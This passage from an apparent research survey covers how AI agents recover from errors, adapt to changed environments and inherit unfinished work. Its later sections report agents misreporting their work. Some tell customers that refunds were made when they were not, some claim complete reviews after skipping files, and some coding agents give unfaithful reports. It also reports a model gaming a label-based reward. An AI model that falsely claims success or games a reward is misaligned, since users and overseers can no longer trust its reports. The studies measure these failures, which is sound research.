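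The figures are correlations, and part of the gap between 60% and 20% probably comes from task difficulty, since an agent is more likely both to repair its errors and to finish when the task is easy. Agents completed the task in a fifth of the runs where they repaired nothing, so some of the errors can't have mattered much. They failed in 40% of the runs with full recovery, perhaps because the annotators missed an error or the agents stopped too early. The models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all date from 2025 and are old by late 2026.

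The researchers also asked whether repairing one error helps an agent repair later ones. They paired each repaired error with every later error in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. Agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type as the earlier one, and 47.5% of those of a different type. The researchers interpret this difference as learning within the run.

A simpler explanation than learning is that the agent was already good at fixing these errors. The pairs include only cases in which the agent had repaired the earlier error, so every same-type pair involves a kind of error it had shown it could fix. An agent that is good at recovering from misplaced clicks will recover from the next one whether or not it learned anything. Showing learning would require comparing an agent's chances of recovery with and without the earlier repair in its context. Runs with many errors also contribute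 many pairs, so a few long runs may weigh heavily in the result.

### Small models and robots

Small models recover much less often. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) examined runs by Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on two tests of multi-turn tool use. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged the runs and found errors in 19.5% of the steps. The agent later recovered from 18.7% of those. It corrected all of its errors in only 14.2% of the runs that contained any, and in only 3.4% of such runs on the harder test, τ²-bench.

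When errors are this frequent, recovering at this rate helps little. With the two averages, the formula for long tasks gives a 50% chance of success at about four steps, compared with about three if the agent never recovered. The formula is too strict because it assumes that every lasting error is fatal, but the comparison shows why a small model has more to gain from making fewer mistakes. Li and Cai then trained the agent on runs that resumed from a saved state with a hint about what had gone wrong. They removed the hints during the training updates so that the agent would learn to recover without them, and average performance improved on both tests.

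Robot control provides a contrast, with a much stronger model working in a less forgiving environment. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed runs in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled robot arms by writing numerical movement commands, across 12 sets of manipulation tasks. With each action, the agent stated the intended result, such as gripping an eraser. A critic then compared that result with the camera images to decide whether the action had worked.

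The agent recovered from 38.9% of its failed actions within ten further actions and from 57.7% by the end of the run. Half of its successful runs contained at least one failed action. But runs with one or two failed actions succeeded only 40.3% of the time, compared with 75.1% for runs with none.

In these failures, the arm missed, dropped or misaligned objects, but it almost never chose the wrong one. An object that slips out of the gripper is usually visible in the next image and still within reach. The agent recovered less often from misalignment than from a failed grasp. Astra also served as the critic, so it judged its own recoveries, although Du and colleagues report that its judgments agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 400 actions.

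The recovery rates so far, with the one from *SecondChance* for comparison, are:

| Setting | Agent | What counts as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks (ReInBench) | Three models | The local error is gone | 54.8% |
| Web tasks (ReInBench) | GPT-5 | The local error is gone | 32.8% |
| Tool use over many turns (Li and Cai) | Qwen3-8B | A judge model finds that the agent later corrected the step | 18.7% |
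| Robot arms (Du and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra | A later action visibly resolves the failed one | 57.7% |
| *SecondChance* | Best of 12 models | Error corrected, protected data intact, task finished, user told the truth | 16% |

The table can't be used to rank the agents because the definitions differ too much. If an agent makes the same bad call ten times and never gets past it, that is one unrepaired error in ReInBench but could be ten for Li and Cai. *SecondChance* has the strictest standard by far and includes errors that may not have been fixable. A rate of about half seems reasonable for visible, local errors made by capable models, but the evidence suggests a much lower rate for complete repairs with nothing left behind.

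### How errors lead to more errors

The formula for long tasks assumes that an agent is as likely to make a mistake after an error as before it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

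Nearly all of the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even Qwen3-32B, the best in the experiment, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistake by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so early mistakes carried forward don't fully explain the decline.

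To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, which is an effect of length alone, while the largest models were almost as accurate as at the start. But in every model that answered without reasoning first, accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, and larger models were no less affected.

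Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and after a long list of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained these models to get answers right instead of continuing a pattern, or because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that didn't write out their reasoning, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

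However, a reasoning model that ignores its past mistakes has not recovered from them. If it correctly adds each new number to a wrong total, every turn is scored as correct but the total stays wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how persistent such an error can be in a small model that doesn't reason first. Qwen3-8B numbered the records in a ledger for 8,000 steps without a counting error. When Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's own earlier lines, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

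Seeing a tool call fail can make a small model more likely to repeat it. Harnesses normally add the failed call and its error message to the context and let the agent continue, relying on the message to make a repeat less likely. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested this on six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, comparing the probability that a model would write a given faulty call before and after it had seen that call fail. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the faulty one rose from 6% to 54%.

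Misunderstood error messages explain little of this. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment, most of the increase remained, and he attributes 83% of the effect simply to the failed call being in the context. The models tend to copy what they have just written. Telling them not to repeat failed calls made no useful difference, but replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

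In Gumaan's tests, deleting the failed attempt and starting again from a clean context, a common recommendation, multiplied the rate of exact repeats by 2.6. Deletion restores the context that produced the failed call, so the model tends to make the same call again. The context has to change after a failure, but the change should not be a copy of the failed action.

It is unclear how far this applies to leading agents. The effect was weaker in the larger models within each family, and most of the exact repeats came from a single family, SmolLM2. A line fitted through the six models suggests that the effect would vanish at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan argues against trusting an extrapolation that far beyond his data. METR's older comparison also suggests that stronger models repeat failed actions less, since GPT-4 often did so and o1 rarely did.

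Earlier research examined whether models could correct their reasoning without outside feedback. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024) concluded that they could not yet do so. That work predates models trained to reason at length before answering, and its setting is harder than the one most agents face, since an agent can run a test or look at the screen.

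Self-correction still lowers success in some recent tests. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested Self-Refine, a method in which a model revises its work in response to its own criticism, on three sets of agent tasks. Average success was lower with the method than without it, by 5 points for Qwen3-14B and 7 for DeepSeek-V3, but by only 0.4 for the newer Qwen3.8-27B.

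### Predicting which errors need help

Agents repair about half of their errors on desktop tasks within a few steps, so intervening after every error would often be unnecessary and might interrupt a repair in progress. The ReInBench team therefore built ReCoF, which predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will fix it alone. It uses the task's goal and at most the last five steps. A formula combines predictions from classifiers trained on past errors and their outcomes with a prediction from a language model.

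| Model that made the errors | Lasting errors caught by asking a language model | Lasting errors caught by ReCoF | ReCoF's warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57% | 75% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44% | 59% | 71% |

ReCoF did better than simply asking, but the test was small. The reported percentages imply that only 23 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors lasted, so the improvement for that model is about two more errors caught. The comparison also omits an obvious alternative: since the median repair time is two steps, a supervisor could wait three or four steps and see whether the error is still there. Waiting would do little harm when the error is a misplaced click, though it would be a poor policy for a payment.

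ReCoF also starts from a known error, and for silent failures, finding the error may be the hardest part. Nobody has tested whether acting on its predictions helps, because the researchers measured only the predictions and never intervened in a run. The *SecondChance* results suggest caution, since even agents given guidance on how to repair an error usually failed to repair it.

### Going back without forgetting

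Another approach is to roll back to a saved state. This can also clear the wrong answers from the agent's context, but on its own it removes the knowledge of what went wrong. Two systems from 2026 try to keep that knowledge.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe software that saves an agent's context and working files before every decision. An agent that is making no progress can choose to rewind by picking an earlier point and summarizing what it has learned, such as which ideas turned out to be wrong. The software then restores the files and context to that point and adds the summary.

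A test of rewinding used 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever an agent submitted its work, a program reported the first unmet requirement, and the agent could continue. A run failed after five consecutive submissions failed on the same requirement. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments without rewinding and 87.8% with it.

The gain comes from undoing a mistake without losing earlier work, as one assignment shows. The agent, running on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, had to repair a library that reads astronomical image files and then produce a catalog. It had to leave six deliberately malformed files unchanged, but it ran the catalog program with a wrong setting and overwrote all six. Without rewinding, it failed because the contents of the replacement files it made differed from the originals. Restarting from the beginning restored the original files but erased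 the finished repairs, and the agent never met all the requirements in 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before it had run the program, kept the repaired library and used the right setting.

The experiments with parts of the system switched off are the most informative:

| Version | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
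| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No summary of the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than no rewinding. If the software restores the context but not the files, the agent continues from a description of a workspace that no longer exists. If it restores both but keeps no summary, the agent returns to its earlier state with nothing to stop it from repeating the mistake, which is the problem Gumaan found with clean restarts.

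Rewinding helped less on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of tasks, where success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had already got stuck and told the agent to try something different. It completed 30% of them with rewinding and 8% without, so most stayed stuck. The system also relies on the checking program to detect errors, so an agent without one might never have a reason to rewind after a silent failure.

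Yu and colleagues' method, Rollback-Induced Reflection, needs no checking program. Another copy of the same model reviews the run every few steps or when the agent asks for help. If this reviewer judges that the agent has gone wrong, the system looks for the latest saved point at which the cause of the problem is absent, to preserve as much good work as possible.

The method also controls more carefully what the agent remembers. If an agent in a text-based game finds a key in a drawer, picks it up and later has to go back to a point before it opened the drawer, it should remember where the key is but not believe that it is still holding it. Yu and colleagues therefore store general facts about the environment, earlier attempts and the reasons for the last failure separately from the agent's current state, which always comes from the restored point.

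Across simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools, the method's average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than the best alternative's, depending on the model. It did worse than an alternative in one of nine comparisons, possibly because a limit of 24 steps left too little time to benefit from going back. With DeepSeek-V3 on the science tasks, the success rate was 67.9% without any recovery method, 70.5% when the agent only kept lessons, 69.4% when it only went back, and 76.8% when it did both.

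A poor recovery method can be worse than none. With DeepSeek-V3, the four methods compared with Rollback-Induced Reflection all had lower average success than an ordinary agent with no recovery method. One of the four, GA-Rollback, went back to an earlier step about three times per science task and scored 15 points lower on average. Rollback-Induced Reflection went back about once per task, but its reviewer can still misdiagnose a failure and lead the agent to repeat the same unproductive steps.

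Simulated worlds are unusually easy to restore. AgentRewind can restore only the files in the agent's workspace. Returning to an earlier state doesn't remove an error that another agent left before the run began, and it can't reverse later changes in the outside world.

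## Terminal tasks in which one condition has been changed

Going back to an earlier step doesn't help an agent whose plan relies on something that is no longer true. If a folder has become read-only, a plan that saves files there will fail however often the agent restarts it. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents adapt in such cases by changing one condition in tasks that an agent had already solved. The agents worked in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer.

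### How AGNI breaks an assumption

Most random changes to a computer would either make no difference to a task or make it impossible. Singh and colleagues therefore built AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), software that derives each change from the way an agent solved the original task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does all the work that needs a language model:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if all eight attempts fail.
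2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and a reference solution, and lists the conditions they relied on that the instructions never promised, such as a writable folder or a certain version of a program.
3. It proposes changes that would each break one of these conditions, for example by making the folder read-only. The instructions and the grading program stay the same, and the instructions don't mention the change.
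4. It builds the changed environment and writes a new reference solution. AGNI keeps the change only if the old reference solution now fails, the new one works, and at least one of eight fresh attempts by GPT-5.5 succeeds.
5. It reviews the fresh attempts. AGNI rejects the change if any of them succeeded without adapting or tried to cheat.

In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background, train a small model and register it. GPT-5.5 had started the server with nohup, a command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes. AGNI added a script, also named nohup, that did not start the server, although starting it directly still worked. One run of GPT-5.4 mini read the log, identified nohup as the obstacle and finished the task without it. Another run of the same model kept trying launch commands that used nohup and never got the server running.

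Singh and colleagues applied AGNI to three collections of terminal tasks and selected 345 pairs, each with an original task and a changed version. Seven models attempted each version five times in the same harness, with at most 32 turns per attempt.

### The adaptation gap

Singh and colleagues use three measures, all based on success in a single run (pass@1):

adaptation gap = success on the original tasks − success on the changed tasks

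disclosure gain = success on the changed tasks when the instructions describe the change − success when they don't

fraction recovered = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

The adaptation gap was large in all three collections. The averages for the seven models are:

| Collection | Pairs | Original | Changed | Gap in points (before rounding) | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 | 37% |
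| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% | 26.0 | 41% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 16.5 | 29% |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in every collection, but the size of the loss varied a lot. On Endless Terminals the results were:

| Model | Original | Changed | Gap in points (before rounding) | Runs that retried a failed approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 9.8% |
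| GPT-5.4 mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 15.2% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 27.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 40.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 28.1% |

GPT-5.4 mini was ahead of Kimi 2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but more than 12 points behind both on the changed ones. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok 4.20 also swapped places, and GPT-5.5 lost its lead. Kimi 2.6 overtook GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2 as well. A buyer who chose between these models by their scores on the original tasks could therefore easily pick the one that does worse when a condition changes.

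The gap in points can understate the effect on a model that had few successes to begin with. On Terminal-Bench 2, the gap was 9.1 points for GPT-5.5, which lost about a tenth of its successes, and 14.3 points for Mistral Large 3, which lost about two thirds.

AGNI keeps only changes that break the old solution, so the gap measures how much less often agents succeed when an assumption has been broken. The experiments don't measure how often assumptions break in real work, so the gap also doesn't show how much success an agent would lose in ordinary use.

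### Noticing a change and diagnosing it

Telling agents about the change recovered most of the lost success. On Endless Terminals, the fraction recovered averaged 71.7% and ranged from 59.2% to 82.1% across the models. The instructions described the exact change but gave no advice on how to deal with it. The remaining gap isn't necessarily a failure of adaptation, because a changed task can be more work even for an agent that knows exactly what changed.

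This looks more encouraging than the results of *SecondChance*, in which most agents failed to correct an error even with guidance. But those agents had already made the error, while Singh and colleagues described the change before the agent's first action, so the agent could avoid the mistake.

The description gave agents both the fact that something had changed and the explanation. To find out which of the two they had lacked, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the undisclosed runs and mark the stages of recovery that each one reached:

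| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized that something was unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the change | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the plan and got past the obstacle | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models noticed the change equally often. They differed most at the next stage, where GPT-5.5 almost always worked out what had changed and Grok 4.20 often didn't. The last row counts only revisions that worked, so Grok 4.20 may have changed its plan more than 47.1% of the time.

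Two runs of GPT-OSS-120B show that an agent can notice a problem without diagnosing it. The task was to create one file for each of three software releases listed in a table. AGNI had repeated the table's header line before the third release, so both runs at first produced four files. In one run, the agent opened the table, found the extra header and rebuilt the files correctly. In the other, it blamed a blank line without looking, tried to delete a file under the wrong name, saw that there were still four files and declared the task complete.

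Models that adapted poorly also tended to repeat failed approaches. After retrying a failed approach, Grok 4.20 retried it again on the next step 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. For every model, a revision was more likely to lead to success if a diagnosis came first. The success rates with and without a diagnosis were 96% and 68% for GPT-5.5, and 64% and 20% for Grok 4.20. The diagnosis may not have caused the success, since changes that are easier to diagnose are probably also easier to work around. The judge also had access to each run's result. It was instructed not to treat a pass as evidence of a diagnosis, but the result may still have influenced its labels.

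GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort, while Grok 4.20 ran in a version that doesn't reason before it answers, and this may explain part of the difference between them. It can't be the only cause, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and had the smallest gap on Endless Terminals.

Raising a model's effort setting had mixed results. Going from low to high effort raised GPT-5.4 mini's success on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and narrowed the gap between its success on original and changed tasks from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B gained 13 points on changed tasks but also 9 on the original ones, so its gap shrank only from 52.8 to 48.9 points. Kimi 2.6 did best on changed tasks at medium effort, with 74.7%, and dropped to 70.8% at high effort.

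### GPT-5.5 as builder, judge and contestant

GPT-5.5 built and filtered the changed tasks, judged the runs, and was also one of the seven models tested. This affects the results in several ways, not all of which favor GPT-5.5.

AGNI kept only changes that GPT-5.5 had overcome at least once in eight attempts, at the same high effort it used in the test. This favors GPT-5.5 over the other models. It also leaves out solvable changes that GPT-5.5 can't handle, so the gaps would probably be larger on a broader set. But AGNI also excluded changes that GPT-5.5 sometimes got past without adapting, which widens the gaps.

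The changes targeted GPT-5.5's habits, so other models could have avoided them by working differently, but they rarely did. The other models used the changed component in at least 90.7% of their runs on the changed tasks, and at most 2.7% of their successful runs avoided it.

Singh and colleagues also selected the 345 pairs to cover a range of difficulty and realism, rather than drawing them at random from everything AGNI had produced, so the average gap depends partly on the mix they chose. GPT-5.4 mini was one of the two models they used to measure difficulty. If the selection has more of the pairs that GPT-5.4 mini found hard than a random sample would, that model's gap is inflated relative to the others. This possibility weakens the evidence for the most striking change in the rankings, but not for the swap between GPT-OSS-120B and Grok 4.20.

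GPT-5.5 also rated how likely the changes were to occur in practice, and gave 72% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5. Some look ordinary, such as a leftover setting that overrides an application's choice of database, but a fake nohup script that blocks one server looks more like sabotage. Some pairs also differ in more than one respect. For a task about recovering lost edits from a project's history, AGNI also rebuilt the history and simplified its earlier versions.

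None of this is likely to explain away the gap, which appears for all seven models in all three collections. The gap's exact size in points is much less certain and should not be applied to other kinds of change.

### Training agents for changed environments

An obvious remedy is to train agents in environments that vary. Robotics researchers already do this with domain randomization, in which they vary a simulator's appearance or physics so that a robot learns not to depend on those details. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* that developers of language-model agents should adopt such methods instead of treating the problem as new.

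Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a small model, Qwen3-8B. They used two forms of reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that leads to success. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. On Endless Terminals tasks that were not part of the training, the results were:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original | Changed | Gap in points (before rounding) |
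|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| Ordinary tasks, GRPO | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| Ordinary tasks, ECHO | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 |
| Half ordinary and half changed, from different tasks, GRPO | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| The same tasks in both versions, GRPO | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |

Ordinary training improved the model on both the original and the changed tasks but widened the gap between them, partly because a model that succeeds more often can lose more points when a condition changes. After GRPO training, the model kept about a fifth of its success rate when a condition changed, the same share as before training. After ECHO training, it kept 38%, although its gap in points was still wider than the untrained model's.

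Training on changed environments brought the gap back to roughly where it had started, but at a much higher level of success. The model now kept about half of its success when tasks were changed, with the same amount of training data and without getting worse at the original tasks. The larger Qwen3-14B showed a similar pattern. It succeeded on 24.6% of changed tasks after ordinary training and 35.5% after training on both versions of the same tasks. The benefit carried over weakly to TB-Lite, where Qwen3-8B's success on changed tasks rose from 2.7% to only 5.0%.

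Singh and colleagues had the model label the purpose of each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Training it with these labels further raised success on changed Endless Terminals tasks, from 29.5% to 37.9%, and reduced the gap to 26.4 points.

They then tried rewarding the behavior of agents that adapt well, with poor results. One scheme gave extra reward when the model labeled a failure as diagnosed or under revision and then tried a new fix. The model followed 88.2% of failures with a "diagnose" or "revise" label within two actions, up from 31.5%. But 41.2% of its commands failed, up from 17.0%, and its success rate on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. The reward depended on labels and command patterns, not on whether a diagnosis was right, so the model could earn it without diagnosing better. Two other schemes, which rewarded the model for checking its work,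 raised success by less than a percentage point.

Another experiment suggests that the weakness isn't specific to one form of training. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on simple map lookups and calculations, one by imitating correct runs and the other by reinforcement learning. Both did well while the tools stayed the same, but did worse when the researchers changed the conditions, for example by making a tool multiply a value by 0.1 instead of 0.5 and updating its description. The version trained by imitation relied too much on memorized tool names, and the version trained by reinforcement learning was bad at recognizing when a task had become impossible.

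### Tools that fail with and without an error message

Many of AGNI's changes produce an error message that points to the problem. When they don't, even the strongest model can fail. One task asks the agent to count the log lines that contain words such as "ERROR". AGNI saved the log files in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search returned zero counts without a warning. In one run, GPT-5.5 found the zeros suspicious but repeated the same kind of search and concluded that the words weren't there. In another run, the weaker GPT-5.4 mini looked at the raw contents of the files, identified the encoding and counted correctly.

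Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, compared silent failures with open ones directly. Their test has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent can't see the whole list of tools, so it has to search for them by describing what it needs, and the shortest solutions take between five and nine tool calls. When the agent searches for a tool it needs, the environment can return a faulty substitute. Suppose the agent wants to look up the status of a refund:

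- With an explicit failure, the substitute returns an error message.
- With a silent failure, it returns a wrong value, such as "tuna".
- With a misleading tool, the agent gets something related but different, such as a tool that looks up the status of the order.

At least one route to the answer always stays open. The researchers blocked the same tools each time, left only one route open and varied only the kind of substitute. Every model they compared was least accurate when failures were silent.

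The run records show why. When a tool failed silently, agents passed its wrong value on to a later tool in 42.2% of cases (55.9% for GPT-5.4). They never did this with an error message, but an error message contains no value to pass on, so the comparison is a little unfair and the difference in accuracy is stronger evidence. The environment rejects calls that use these wrong values, which gives the agent a late warning. A real system might accept them, and the error would then spread further. Misleading tools did little harm by comparison, because agents could usually tell from a tool's description that it was the wrong one.

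GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks when nothing was blocked, around 30% when only one route was left, and 11.4% when only the longest route was left. Difficulty adapting explains only part of the drop to 11.4%, because these agents do worse on tasks with longer solutions even when every tool works.

Agents tended to use whatever their latest searches had returned and to overlook useful tools they had found earlier. In failed runs without blocking, 78.0% of the tool calls that brought an agent no closer to the answer came after it had already found a tool that would have. With blocking, the figure was 71.1%. When an agent stopped with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times, but most models gained less than 5 points.

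The models also failed in different ways. In 77.3% of its failures on unblocked tasks, GPT-5.4 said it couldn't determine the answer, although the instructions said every task could be solved. Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong answer in 81.7% of its failures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash usually kept searching until the run ended. In real use, GPT-5.4's failures would be the easiest to deal with, because the user would know that the job wasn't done.

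Liu, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a single retail setting with invented faults can't represent every real system. Their detailed failure analysis also leaves out the model that did best without blocking, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 77.1% of the tasks.

A clear error message isn't enough on its own for an agent to recover reliably. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 830 questions about databases, each with at least two separate solutions, and a library of 4,450 functions. When the environment disabled the first suitable function the agent tried and told it plainly to use another, accuracy fell from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o and from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

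The main difficulty was finding the alternative. In more than half of the failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When the researchers removed the need to search by listing only the three relevant functions, one of the models, Qwen 2.5 72B, lost only a little accuracy after a failure. Larger models were more accurate overall, but disabling a function reduced their accuracy about as much as it did for smaller models. All of these models are now old, and because of the cost, the researchers ran only preliminary experiments with models that reason at length before answering. The results for GPT-5.4 suggest that newer models still have trouble finding another approach.

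### Interruptions on phones

Much of what changes on a phone has nothing to do with the task, such as an advertisement covering the screen, a tap that doesn't register, or text that is larger than usual. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) added one such disturbance to each of the 116 phone tasks in AndroidWorld, an existing test set. All eight open-source agents tested, built on models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, did worse, by 13 to 36 percentage points.

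After the display layout changed, agents often tapped where a button used to be, saw nothing happen and tapped the same spot again, in extreme cases dozens of times.

The same habit helped agents when the phone dropped or delayed a tap, because they usually tried again and this time it worked. Liu, Da and colleagues conclude that unreliable taps did the least harm to most agents, though their results are less uniform than that suggests. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, for example, lost about 20 points on tasks with unreliable taps and 14 on tasks with a changed display. Judging by the percentages, only 28 tasks involved unreliable taps, so a difference of this size could be due to chance.

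Retrying is a good response only when a fault is temporary, and an agent can't always tell at first whether it is. Agents also sometimes failed to notice that a tap had done nothing and carried on as if it had worked. In some cases they reported the task as complete even though the screen had never advanced.

Pop-ups led to two further kinds of failure. Some agents treated the pop-up as part of the task and worked through its menus until they ran out of steps. Others closed it correctly but resumed at the wrong point, started over or stopped as if they had finished. They had completed the same tasks when nothing interrupted them, so the interruption seems to have made them lose track of what they were doing.

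The researchers then added a step before every action in which the same model checks the screen to see whether the agent is stuck, whether its last action worked, whether something is in the way and whether it is still on task. If it finds a problem, it takes a few corrective steps before the agent continues. With this check, GUI-Owl-7B failed 50 of the disturbed tasks instead of 60, and 35 of the undisturbed tasks instead of 44. It still failed 15 more tasks with the disturbances than without them, compared with 16 before, so the check made the agent better at phone tasks in general but hardly any better at coping with the disturbances.

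## Taking over work that was wrongly reported as finished

Agents often continue work that someone else began, such as code that another agent wrote in an earlier session. If the first agent wrongly reported the work as finished, the next agent inherits a silent failure and can find it only by checking the work against the original request.

### How often agents claim success falsely

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, in which agents built on eight models handled requests such as flight changes and refunds. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In the airline and retail conversations, 45% to 48% of the failures were false successes, in which the agent told the customer it had done something it hadn't, such as paying a refund that didn't appear in the company's database. Advani sorted the failures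 automatically by the wording of the agent's last message, and human labels agreed for 91.5% of a sample of 200.

False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The share also varied by setting. It was only 3% in conversations about phone service, perhaps because the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani warns that 15 false successes from a single setting can't establish the reason.

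Newer models also misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of documents or code and then checked which files they had opened. Every collection was small enough for the model to take in at once, and a file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Across 12 models, the agent missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs it claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, although the instructions asked it to report what it had covered. Four of the models, with 100 runs each, did as follows:

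| Model | Read something from every file | Missed files and said so | Missed files and didn't mention it | Missed files and claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed deliberately planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

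These were artificial tasks, but Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found the same problem in real work. They checked 435 reports that coding agents had given to developers, and 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. (An unsupported claim may still be true, so the share with a false claim could be lower.)

In one example, a user complained that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and reported that this "ensures tables exist". But the code discarded every command it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment. The user discovered the failure by restarting the server and getting the same errors. Another agent taking over at that point would have found a real code change that looked like a solution.

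### How SWE-Residual is built

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, a benchmark from October 2026, measured how well agents cope with such a start. They used two existing collections: DeepSWE, which consists of long programming tasks in code repositories, and Terminal-Bench, in which the agent can change anything on a machine. The procedure has five steps:

1. An agent running on one of three open-weight models attempts a task from the normal starting point, with up to eight hours to finish.
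2. Li and colleagues keep the result only if the agent changed something and declared the task complete, but the work fails the hidden tests.
3. Two people check that the attempt was a coherent effort to do what the request asked, and that the hidden tests match the request.
4. The researchers rebuild the state that the first agent left behind. On DeepSWE, its changes appear as uncommitted edits, which are changes to files that nobody has yet recorded in the project's history. On Terminal-Bench, the state can also include installed software and running programs.
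5. A second agent receives this state and the original request. Nobody tells it that there was an earlier attempt or that the attempt failed.

An agent that inherits the work has the same hidden tests, harness and budget as one that starts from scratch, so only the starting state differs. The final set has 198 inherited states, 165 from 90 DeepSWE tasks and 33 from 21 Terminal-Bench tasks.

Most of the DeepSWE states look nearly finished. The median state has 1,164 added lines and passes 98.4% of the hidden tests. That percentage exaggerates the progress, because it includes tests that already passed before the first agent did anything. Still, one might expect a thousand lines of mostly working code to give the second agent a head start. Instead, all five models did much worse with it than without it:

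| Model | DeepSWE, from scratch | DeepSWE, inherited | Loss in points (before rounding) | Terminal-Bench, from scratch | Terminal-Bench, inherited | Loss in points (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 52.2 | 47.6% | 14.3% | 33.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 53.5 | 38.1% | 14.3% | 23.8 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 32.0 | 71.4% | 36.5% | 34.9 |
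| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 44.8 | 42.9% | 20.6% | 22.2 |
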